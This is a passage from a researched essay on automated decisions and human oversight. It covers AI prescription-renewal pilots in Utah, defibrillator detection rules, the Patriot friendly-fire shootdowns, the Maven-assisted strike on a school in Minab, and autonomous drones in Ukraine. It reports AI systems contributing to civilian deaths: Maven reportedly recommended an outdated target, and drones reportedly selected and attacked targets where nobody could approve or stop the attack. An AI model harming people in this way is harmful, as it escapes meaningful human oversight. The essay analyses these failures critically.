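| Passing score for the first stage | None in the signed agreement | At least 95 per cent agreement and no missed exclusions |

The FAQ adds that two doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first stage. If a severe harm or critical failure occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve every prescription. Doctronic's signed agreement has no equivalent rule for bringing back doctors' approval.

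Nolla's software has the more ambitious task, but its pilot is probably the safer of the two. If it wrongly turns a patient away, their acne will last longer, and the wrong cream will usually do no more than irritate the skin. If Doctronic's software wrongly renews or refuses a blood thinner, the patient could die. Fisher and colleagues' distinction between how independently a machine works and how much it does applies here, because Nolla's software handles one condition and Doctronic's handles dozens.

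Software can apply some of the exclusions more reliably than others. Conventional code can enforce the age limit once somebody has verified the patient's date of birth. The severity limit depends on the software's own assessment of the acne, and the pregnancy rule depends on what the patient knows and is willing to say.

Even after the system passes the test, its true agreement rate is also somewhat uncertain. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 89 to 98 per cent.

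### What 250 reviews can show about rare harms

Suppose that doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. By the same reasoning as for a car's failure-free miles, the highest error rate q still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012.

At that rate, about 1.2 per cent, the next 10,000 renewals would contain about 120 serious errors. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

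| Reviews without a serious error | Highest error rate still compatible | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 34 |
| 250 (Doctronic, one group) | 1.2% | 84 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 167 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% | 418 |

Reviewing 250 renewals is a good way to catch common mistakes. If 5 per cent of renewals contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 250 would be about three in a million. The real rate of serious errors is probably well below 1.2 per cent, but the main reason to think so is that most of the drugs are fairly safe and most of the patients have taken them before, and the 250 reviews add little further evidence.

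Doctors would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error to show that such errors happen less than once in 10,000 renewals. At the rate Doctronic received requests up to September, that would take almost ten years, even if every request ended in a renewal. A pilot of this size cannot show that serious errors are that rare, so the state has to limit them in other ways, mainly by choosing which drugs are on the list.

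The third phase is also poorly suited to finding rare errors. If the software makes ten serious errors, a random 10 per cent sample has a 35 per cent chance of including none of them, and a 5 per cent sample has a 60 per cent chance. Doctors could find more by reviewing every blood thinner and steroid renewal and only a few of the rest. They would still miss errors that come from information the software never collected. To find those, someone would have to follow the patients and see who ended up in hospital.

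### A named doctor who may not have looked

The FAQ says that every prescription goes out under the name and licence of a doctor, who either approves it or sets the protocol the AI follows. In Doctronic's third phase, at least 90 per cent of renewals would carry the name of a doctor who had not reviewed them. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they do not deal with the patient directly.

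On 24 November 2026 the office published a draft law that is stricter about what counts as supervision. Nonalgorithmic reports that "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many cases to judge properly would not count. Only the first phase of Doctronic's pilot could meet this definition, which is similar to close human supervision.

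The draft would allow systems without such review, but only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice. Patients could sue those who control the system as if they were health care providers, and could recover the full amount from any one of them. The people who wrote the drug list and set the thresholds for escalation could then be sued over a bad renewal, even if a doctor's name was on it.

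## Implanted defibrillators: a randomised test of rules set in advance

Heart specialists have carried out the kind of comparison that Utah's agreement with Doctronic lacks, using implanted defibrillators, which treat dangerous heart rhythms with electricity. In a trial called MADIT-RIT, they randomly assigned 1,500 patients' defibrillators, all from the same manufacturer, to follow one of three sets of rules. Patients whose devices were slower to act had far fewer needless treatments, and fewer of them died.

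### How the device decides

A doctor places the defibrillator under the skin near the collarbone and runs one or more wires from it into the heart. It is mainly used to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient passes out within seconds and, without a shock, usually dies within minutes. The device also treats ventricular tachycardia, a fast but more organised rhythm that may turn into fibrillation, cause few symptoms or stop by itself. Nobody can approve a shock in the time available, so the device acts alone.

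Engineers wrote most of the defibrillator's rules by hand instead of having software learn them from examples, and the patient's doctor fills in the numbers. Learned software is used with some related implants. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* describes AI programs that check recordings from implanted heart monitors for false alarms, but those monitors cannot deliver a shock.

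In *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) explain how their company's devices, which the trial used, work. The device measures the time between heartbeats and keeps the ten most recent intervals. Suppose the doctor has set it to treat rates of 200 beats a minute or more, or intervals of 0.3 seconds or less. Once eight of the ten intervals are that short, a timer starts. If fewer than six are short, the timer goes back to zero. If the heart is still racing when the timer reaches a preset delay, say 2.5 seconds, treatment begins. At 200 beats a minute, the device takes 2.4 seconds to count eight short intervals and waits another 2.5, so it starts to act after about five seconds.

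The device may begin with pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses that can interrupt a tachycardia, usually without pain. A shock takes several more seconds because the device has to charge first.

Hearts also race during exercise, or because of disorders of the upper chambers that are rarely an immediate danger. The device therefore checks whether the fast rhythm began suddenly, whether it is regular and how fast the upper chambers are beating. The engineers wrote a table that lists whether to treat or hold back for each of the eight combinations. For example, the device should treat a sudden, regular rhythm but hold back if the rhythm is gradual and irregular. If the lower chambers are beating faster than the upper ones, the device can treat even if the table lists "hold back". Doctors can also switch on a second timer, so that if the device holds back and the heart is still racing when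 the time runs out, it treats the rhythm anyway.

### Two ways to be wrong

A defibrillator can fail to treat a patient who needs it, and a missed fibrillation is usually fatal. It can also treat a patient who does not need it. Shocks are painful and can make patients anxious, and according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, needless ones can set off a dangerous rhythm.

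If a defibrillator had to treat now or never, that difference would favour acting quickly. By the same arithmetic as for a diagnostic threshold, if a miss were 100 times as bad as a needless shock, the device should treat whenever the probability of a dangerous rhythm was above about 1 per cent. But a defibrillator can wait a few seconds and check again, and by then the rhythm may have stopped.

### The trial

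Arthur Moss and colleagues published the results of the MADIT-RIT trial in 2012, in *Reduction in inappropriate therapy and mortality through ICD programming*. The patients' weak hearts put them at risk of a dangerous ventricular rhythm, but they had not yet had one. The researchers followed them for an average of 1.4 years. Boston Scientific paid for the trial.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
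|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Delay at 170 to 199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Delay at 200 to 249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Delay at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with needless treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients treated for a real ventricular arrhythmia | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

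If a patient's heart jumps to 180 beats a minute for 20 seconds and then recovers, the conventional device starts treatment after about five seconds, unless its other checks prevent this. The high-rate device only records the episode. The delayed device gives no treatment because the heart slows down before the delay ends. But for fibrillation at 300 beats a minute, the new rules add only a second and a half to the delay.

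Allowing for how long each patient was in the trial, the high-rate rules cut the risk of a first needless treatment by 79 per cent and the delayed rules by 76 per cent. Most of the needless treatment the rules prevented was pacing, not shocks. The risk of death was 55 per cent lower with the high-rate rules, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. It was 44 per cent lower with the delayed rules, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

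The conventional devices treated more than twice as many patients for genuine ventricular arrhythmias as the high-rate devices did, but the conventional group also had the most deaths. A trial was necessary because doctors who judged the rules by counting these apparent rescues would have chosen the conventional ones.

### Why waiting helped

Many of those rescues were probably unnecessary. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many slower tachycardias end on their own, because treatment of genuine arrhythmias fell with no rise in harm. A later analysis of the trial, described by De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, supports this. It found that many arrhythmias stopped during the longer delay and that patients whose arrhythmias persisted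 still got treatment, with no increase in fainting or deaths.

Other trials had similar results. De Sensi and colleagues report that in a study called PREPARE, 9 per cent of patients with less aggressive settings had a shock in the first year, compared with 17 per cent of other patients. In ADVANCE III, a longer detection time reduced treatments by 37 per cent without making patients less safe.

The drop in deaths is harder to explain. Needless treatment might kill some people, since both shocks and pacing can disturb a heart that was beating adequately. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, found that patients who had needless treatment were 2.6 times as likely to die as those who had not. But those patients may have had sicker hearts to begin with. Patients who had appropriate shocks were 6.3 times as likely to die,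 but that does not show that the shocks killed them.

Another result from Ruwald and colleagues makes this explanation less convincing. The risk of death with conventional rules was about 2.2 times the risk with high-rate rules, and it was still 2.0 times as high after they adjusted for the treatments each patient had received. If the extra treatments had caused most of the extra deaths, the adjustment should have removed most of the difference. The College had suspected pacing in particular, but patients who had only appropriate pacing were no more likely to die than others, although this estimate is imprecise.

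Moss and colleagues designed the trial mainly to measure needless treatment, and only 71 patients died, 23 of them from causes unrelated to the heart. If four more patients in the high-rate group had died, a simple comparison of its death rate with the conventional group's would not have been statistically significant. The College called the results "hypothesis generating". The drop in needless treatment is beyond reasonable doubt. Slower rules probably also save some lives, but a large effect on deaths in a small trial is often an overestimate, so I would not expect the risk to halve everywhere.

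### Accepting some missed arrhythmias

Bruce Wilkoff, a heart specialist at the Cleveland Clinic, wrote in an editorial on the trial that devices should wait until they are certain. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes his warning that this means "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" and his prediction that more patients will survive overall.

This trade-off is easier to justify than a similar one for cars, because the same patient bears both risks. Before anything has happened, the slower rules improve each typical patient's odds, as the drug did for all three patients in Francis and Karhu's example when the stages were equally likely. A doctor can also change the settings for a patient whose odds are different. If a patient is known to have a slow tachycardia, the doctor can set the device to start treating at 10 to 20 beats a minute below that tachycardia's rate.

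Wilkoff and other specialists then published a consensus statement for several heart-rhythm societies in 2015. For patients with no history of dangerous rhythms, it recommended that treatment start at a heart rate of between 185 and 200 beats a minute. Wilkoff (2016) cautions that the advice is for adults and might not suit children, whose doctors have often set higher thresholds. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that needless shocks fell rapidly after doctors raised the threshold for fibrillation to between 220 and 250 and lengthened the detection time, with no loss of sensitivity to life-threatening rhythms.

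### One maker's numbers in another maker's device

The consensus statement applied to every manufacturer's devices, but each trial had tested only one manufacturer's. Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators*, describe ten patients whose devices worked normally but did not treat a life-threatening rhythm in time. Five died of untreated fibrillation, four needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and a delayed shock from the implant saved the tenth. For seven of the ten, the thresholds followed the general advice, but no published trial had tested them on that manufacturer's devices.

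One was a 66-year-old man with a St. Jude Medical device. His doctors had set it to treat heart rates of 190 beats per minute or more, which was within the recommended range, although the trial of that company's devices had used 180. His heart went into a tachycardia too slow to trigger treatment, and then into fibrillation. The device detected the fibrillation and began to charge. But fibrillation produces weak, uneven signals, and the device missed some of them, so it measured the gaps between beats as longer than they were. After enough gaps that implied a rate below 190, it classified the rhythm as normal and cancelled the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart, but he died of brain damage. Thøgersen and colleagues concluded that the device would have delivered the shock if its threshold had been 180.

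An 87-year-old man died because of the way his defibrillator counted fast heartbeats. The Medtronic device was set to treat tachycardia from only 150 beats a minute, but it required 32 fast intervals in a row, and the count returned to zero whenever it missed a beat during his fibrillation. Boston Scientific's rule requires eight fast intervals out of ten, so it tolerates an occasional missed beat. A rate threshold that is safe with one company's counting rule may therefore be dangerous with another's. If a regulator or medical society standardises only the threshold, devices may still respond differently to the same heart rhythm.

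Ten cases cannot show how often this happens. In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019) revised the settings for each manufacturer to make such failures less likely, but argued that trials and large registries should count for more than individual cases. They pointed out that doctors keep detailed records of failures to treat, but patients who avoid a needless shock never know it.

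Their advice still goes beyond what the trials tested. One of their two options for Boston Scientific's devices matches the high-rate group's rule in MADIT-RIT, but the other combines rates and delays that no group in that trial had. For devices from Abbott, which now owns St. Jude Medical, they recommend 187 beats a minute, which is above the tested 180 but closer to it than the 66-year-old's setting was.

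### Deaths that nobody investigates

Failures to treat can also go unnoticed because hospitals rarely read a defibrillator's memory after its owner dies, as Monkhouse explains in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*. Barts Heart Centre in London had reviewed 849 patients with its own version of the slower settings and found no missed arrhythmias over about 20 months. Later, data that happened to be downloaded after death showed that six patients in its clinic had died unexpectedly without the shocks they needed. In another trial, researchers examined the devices of 24 people who had died suddenly and found that six of the devices had responded unsatisfactorily.

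These proportions are a poor guide to a typical patient's risk, because doctors tend to examine a device when they already suspect a problem. They don't undermine MADIT-RIT, which counted every death whether or not anyone had examined the device. If the high-rate rules caused some deaths by missing arrhythmias, the 16 already include them. The lack of examinations matters more for settings that no randomised trial has compared. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treat only rates above 220, and reports no deaths attributed to the settings, but this is less reassuring if nobody routinely checks the devices. Monkhouse proposes reading every device after death, preferably within two days, much as investigators recover an aircraft's flight recorder.

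### Old settings in new devices

Many patients still have the kind of settings that did worse in the trial. *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* (Saleh, Arnold and colleagues) examined 1,815 European patients who received a device between 2018 and 2022 and had no history of dangerous rhythms. Of their devices, 69 per cent did not meet the recommended limits on treatment, and 35 per cent could treat heart rates of 180 beats per minute or lower. *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (Santobuono, 2026) found that only 15 per cent of devices in Italy followed the consensus settings by 2023, and that doctors rarely changed the settings later. A defibrillator usually keeps its first settings until a doctor changes them, whereas Waymo can send a new rule to its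 whole fleet.

### Asking the patient

A wearable defibrillator, which people use for a few weeks or months, sounds a warning before a shock, and a patient who is awake can press a button to stop it. In a European study of 781 wearers that De Sensi and colleagues discuss, 22 people stopped 47 shocks this way. About half of those episodes were genuine, sustained ventricular tachycardias in which the patient was still conscious enough to press the button.

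Someone who can press the button still has blood reaching the brain, which heart rate alone does not show. If nobody responds, the device delivers the shock. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests giving people with implants a similar choice through a phone app. The designers would still have to decide how long the device should wait for a response and what it should do when the phone is in another room.

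## When a person approves what the machine has already classified: Patriot and Maven

Someone who stops a shock from a wearable defibrillator has information that the device lacks. Human approval prevents a mistake only if the person has better information than the machine, or makes better use of the same information, and has time to act on it. Many people would rather rely on human approval than on rules set in advance, especially in war. American soldiers operating the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003 had neither enough information nor much time. Human approval of targets suggested by Maven, software that US forces used in the 2026 war on Iran, is harder to judge because the Pentagon has published little about it.

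### How a Tornado became a missile

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like Patriot's.

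At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force inquiry found.

Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an electronic challenge. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

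The Patriot crew had no orders to attack aircraft, but their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. Once the computer had wrongly labelled the Tornado as one, those rules let them fire at it.

The electronic challenge should have prevented this. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground unit sends a signal and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery challenged the Tornado in Mode 4 and got no reply. The aircraft's equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any challenge during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the airmen didn't know they needed them.

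The Patriot battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although if the aircraft's equipment had no power, it might not have responded in Mode 1 either.

An enemy missile does not answer an identification challenge, so Patriot's criteria counted a failure to reply as a sign of a missile. This made sense for a battery under attack, but a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment could not reply either. That single fault removed the aircraft's main protection and also made it look more like a target.

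### One minute to decide

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. The slower defibrillator settings worked for a similar reason, because a patient's heart often recovers during the delay. But if the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile, it would have kept coming and might have killed the crew.

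The crew had little information apart from the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Army also taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little about Iraq's weapons or how to spot a false alarm. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the operators had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing rules, and its investigators found no negligence.

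If the crew followed their rules and training, their approval added almost nothing to the computer's classification. The people who wrote the criteria, the rules of engagement and the training course had largely made the decision already, but for a different situation, in which most objects flying towards a battery would be hostile.

### Two friendly aircraft among eleven targets

In early April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its public summary gives no minute-by-minute account of the shootdown. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked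 the pilot's aircraft first.

The board's figures show why trusting the symbol was a bad policy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about one in 20,000 flights. The crews also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and certainly or probably stopped all nine. Of the 11 targets the board counts, two, or 18 per cent, were therefore friendly. That share was high despite the low error rate because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. The eye-screening device has the same problem when few patients are ill, although its false alarms lead to a specialist's appointment.

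The board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised the weak links between Patriot and other air-defence systems. The operating protocol was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not when many friendly aircraft are flying. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

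In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and for each aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off. The Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The American board expected a successor system called MEADS to bring better communications around 2015, but the United States decided in 2011 not to buy it.

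### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, made by the software company Palantir, helps staff choose targets and plan attacks but does not fire weapons. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which reports a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed munitions and lines of attack.

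The war began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. By the summer, Maven had supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had started sending pupils home because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168.

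The school was next to a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building itself, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

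The American government has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the compound, but has not directly accepted responsibility. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

### What officials and companies say about the cause

Nearly everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials and others familiar with that unpublished investigation. They agree most that the intelligence was outdated. Central Command used target coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The official said Central Command received the investigators' findings in April but delayed them because it needed to investigate further.

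The school was not hard to find, since it had a website and had been online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Newsweek also describes ignored warnings.

Accounts of AI's role differ. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI among a series of preventable failures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. Both explanations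 could be right, since Maven may have turned an outdated record into a proposed target that people then accepted without checking. But nobody has published evidence of what the person who approved the strike saw.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This defence is weak while the evidence remains secret. By November the company was emphasising civilian protection in its dealings with Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

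Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time, although Anthropic was disputing its military uses with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, according to The Next Web. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed this too.

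They are probably right. But if a person approved the strike, the approval did not protect the school, and the fact that someone gave it is little evidence of how well they had checked.

### Why targets per hour do not give the review time

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that each target got 86 seconds of human attention, but this would be true only if one team reviewed them all, one after another, on that day. If k teams work in parallel, the average time available for each target is

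T = k × 24 hours / 1,000.

Ten teams would have about 14 minutes for each target, and 50 teams would have 72 minutes. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers.

Staff may also have done much of the work before the war. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike on the school was probably due to an error on the target list. A building can be on such a list for years, and if this one was, the military had far longer to check it than the Patriot crew had to check the Tornado. An average also does not show differences between targets. Staff may have to decide on a moving missile launcher within minutes, but they usually have longer for a building.

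Staff could spend an hour choosing the weapon and the direction of attack without asking whether the building was still a military one. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance, but Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Utah's reviewing doctors are in a similar position when they check a prescription using only the information Doctronic's chatbot collected.

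Speed matters in a less direct way. Semafor reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. If an analyst still needs an hour to compare satellite images, that check becomes the slowest step, and commanders who want more targets have a reason to skip it. If one target record in a thousand were as badly out of date as the one for Minab, a few dozen strikes would probably not rely on any such record, but in 13,500 strikes the military should expect 13 or 14.

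### An experiment on wrong advice

The safety driver in Tempe had stopped watching the road, but people can also defer to a machine that is wrong when they are looking carefully. To measure this, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on the standard scale. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

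| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have rated 28 of the last 40 mammograms correctly, or 70 per cent. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would get about 71 per cent right, which is almost the same. The inexperienced ones would do worse, at about 62 per cent, because they rejected some good advice and accepted most of the bad advice.

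The study was small, and a hospital would soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. But people might be no better at catching the errors of a more accurate product, just as safety drivers watch less carefully when failures are rare.

Training may help less than hoped. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course could therefore do harm if it makes operators comfortable with a system without showing them how it fails.

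### What approval can still add

A person who looks at the evidence directly can catch mistakes that someone who only confirms a label will miss. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since then, and the reported fault in Minab was in a database, not in image recognition. But a gap that large would justify having an analyst study the picture before seeing the machine's answer.

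People may also see a reason not to attack a target that the machine has identified correctly. Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that could matter in a decision to kill, and that a person with good judgement may notice one that no rule mentions. People have this advantage only if they can see the situation. The Patriot crew saw only a symbol on a screen, which gave them no basis for a moral judgement.

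Wood and Rebera also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, which would make it wasteful to have officers approve a thousand targets in the same way. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine, which would be a duty to escalate. The military could also make every target record expire after a fixed period, so that nobody could approve a strike until an analyst had compared recent images with old ones. Neither rule depends on an officer having doubts, and either might have saved the children in Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which international humanitarian law requires.

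Approval also needs a rule for what happens after it fails. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that after grave harm to civilians, nothing requires US forces to pause, order an independent audit or publicly account for what happened. In 2003, Patriots shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 less than two weeks apart. Switching off every Patriot battery after the first shootdown would have exposed troops to Iraqi missiles. A narrower rule, that crews could no longer fire on the anti-radiation label alone, would have exposed them much less, but it would not have saved Lieutenant White, whose aircraft had the other label.

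## Attack drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

Patriot crews approved each launch in 2003, and American officials say people approved the strike on the school in Minab. But in Ukraine, drones have reportedly picked targets when nobody could approve or stop the attack. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers this way near Bakhmut in 2024, and a Russian drone killed three civilians beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia attack is much better, though most of it comes from Ukrainian officials.

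### Following a target that a pilot has chosen

Both armies already used AI in many drones, but mainly for the last part of the flight, after a pilot had picked the target. Russia's Molniya is a cheap drone shaped like a model aeroplane. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, the operator marks a target on the video and the drone then follows it. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone continues the attack. The software doesn't need to identify the object, because a person has already decided to attack it.

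That person can see what is around the target until the link fails. If it fails ten seconds before impact, someone walking at a normal pace can cover about 14 metres before the drone hits, and the drone will not turn away. So even this arrangement depends on a rule set in advance, that the drone continues when nobody can call it back. But the pilot's information is only seconds old, while the people who send a drone that picks its own target may have last seen the place before launch, if they saw it at all.

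### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026. It took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked what they found. Kokhanovskyy said of a drone in this setting, called "Terminator Mode", that "everything it sees will be killed".

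The drones sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial.

This evidence is weak because it all comes from one man. He was in a position to know, and the story could embarrass his government, which officially prohibits such attacks. But he has a commercial reason to tell journalists that his drones can find and kill people by themselves. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. In August, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* called his statements the only evidence that such drones had killed soldiers.

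The later inspection is weak evidence of what the drones hit. A pilot can see bodies and a wrecked truck from the air, but soldiers near Chasiv Yar were also under attack from other weapons. Unless somebody had filmed the same ground just before the test, the pilots could not be sure which weapon had caused the damage. It is also unclear what happened to most of the drones, because ten of them apparently hit about three targets. The others must have missed, crashed, hit the same targets again or hit something the pilots did not find.

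The test probably took place, and it may well have killed people, but nobody has shown publicly that it did. Some later accounts are more confident. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drones killed at least two combatants, a figure that seems to come from Kokhanovskyy's "a couple".

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

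Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported Ukrainian investigators' conclusions in The New York Times, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target itself, "most likely" propane tanks, because its makers had trained it to recognise and strike them. It never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building.

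Ukraine believes Russia had been testing such drones on the city since May. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the tests had targeted pumps and tanks at petrol stations, and military recruitment centres. They did not know why Russia had chosen these targets.

The investigators' conclusion combines several findings, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists. Most of them have another possible explanation:

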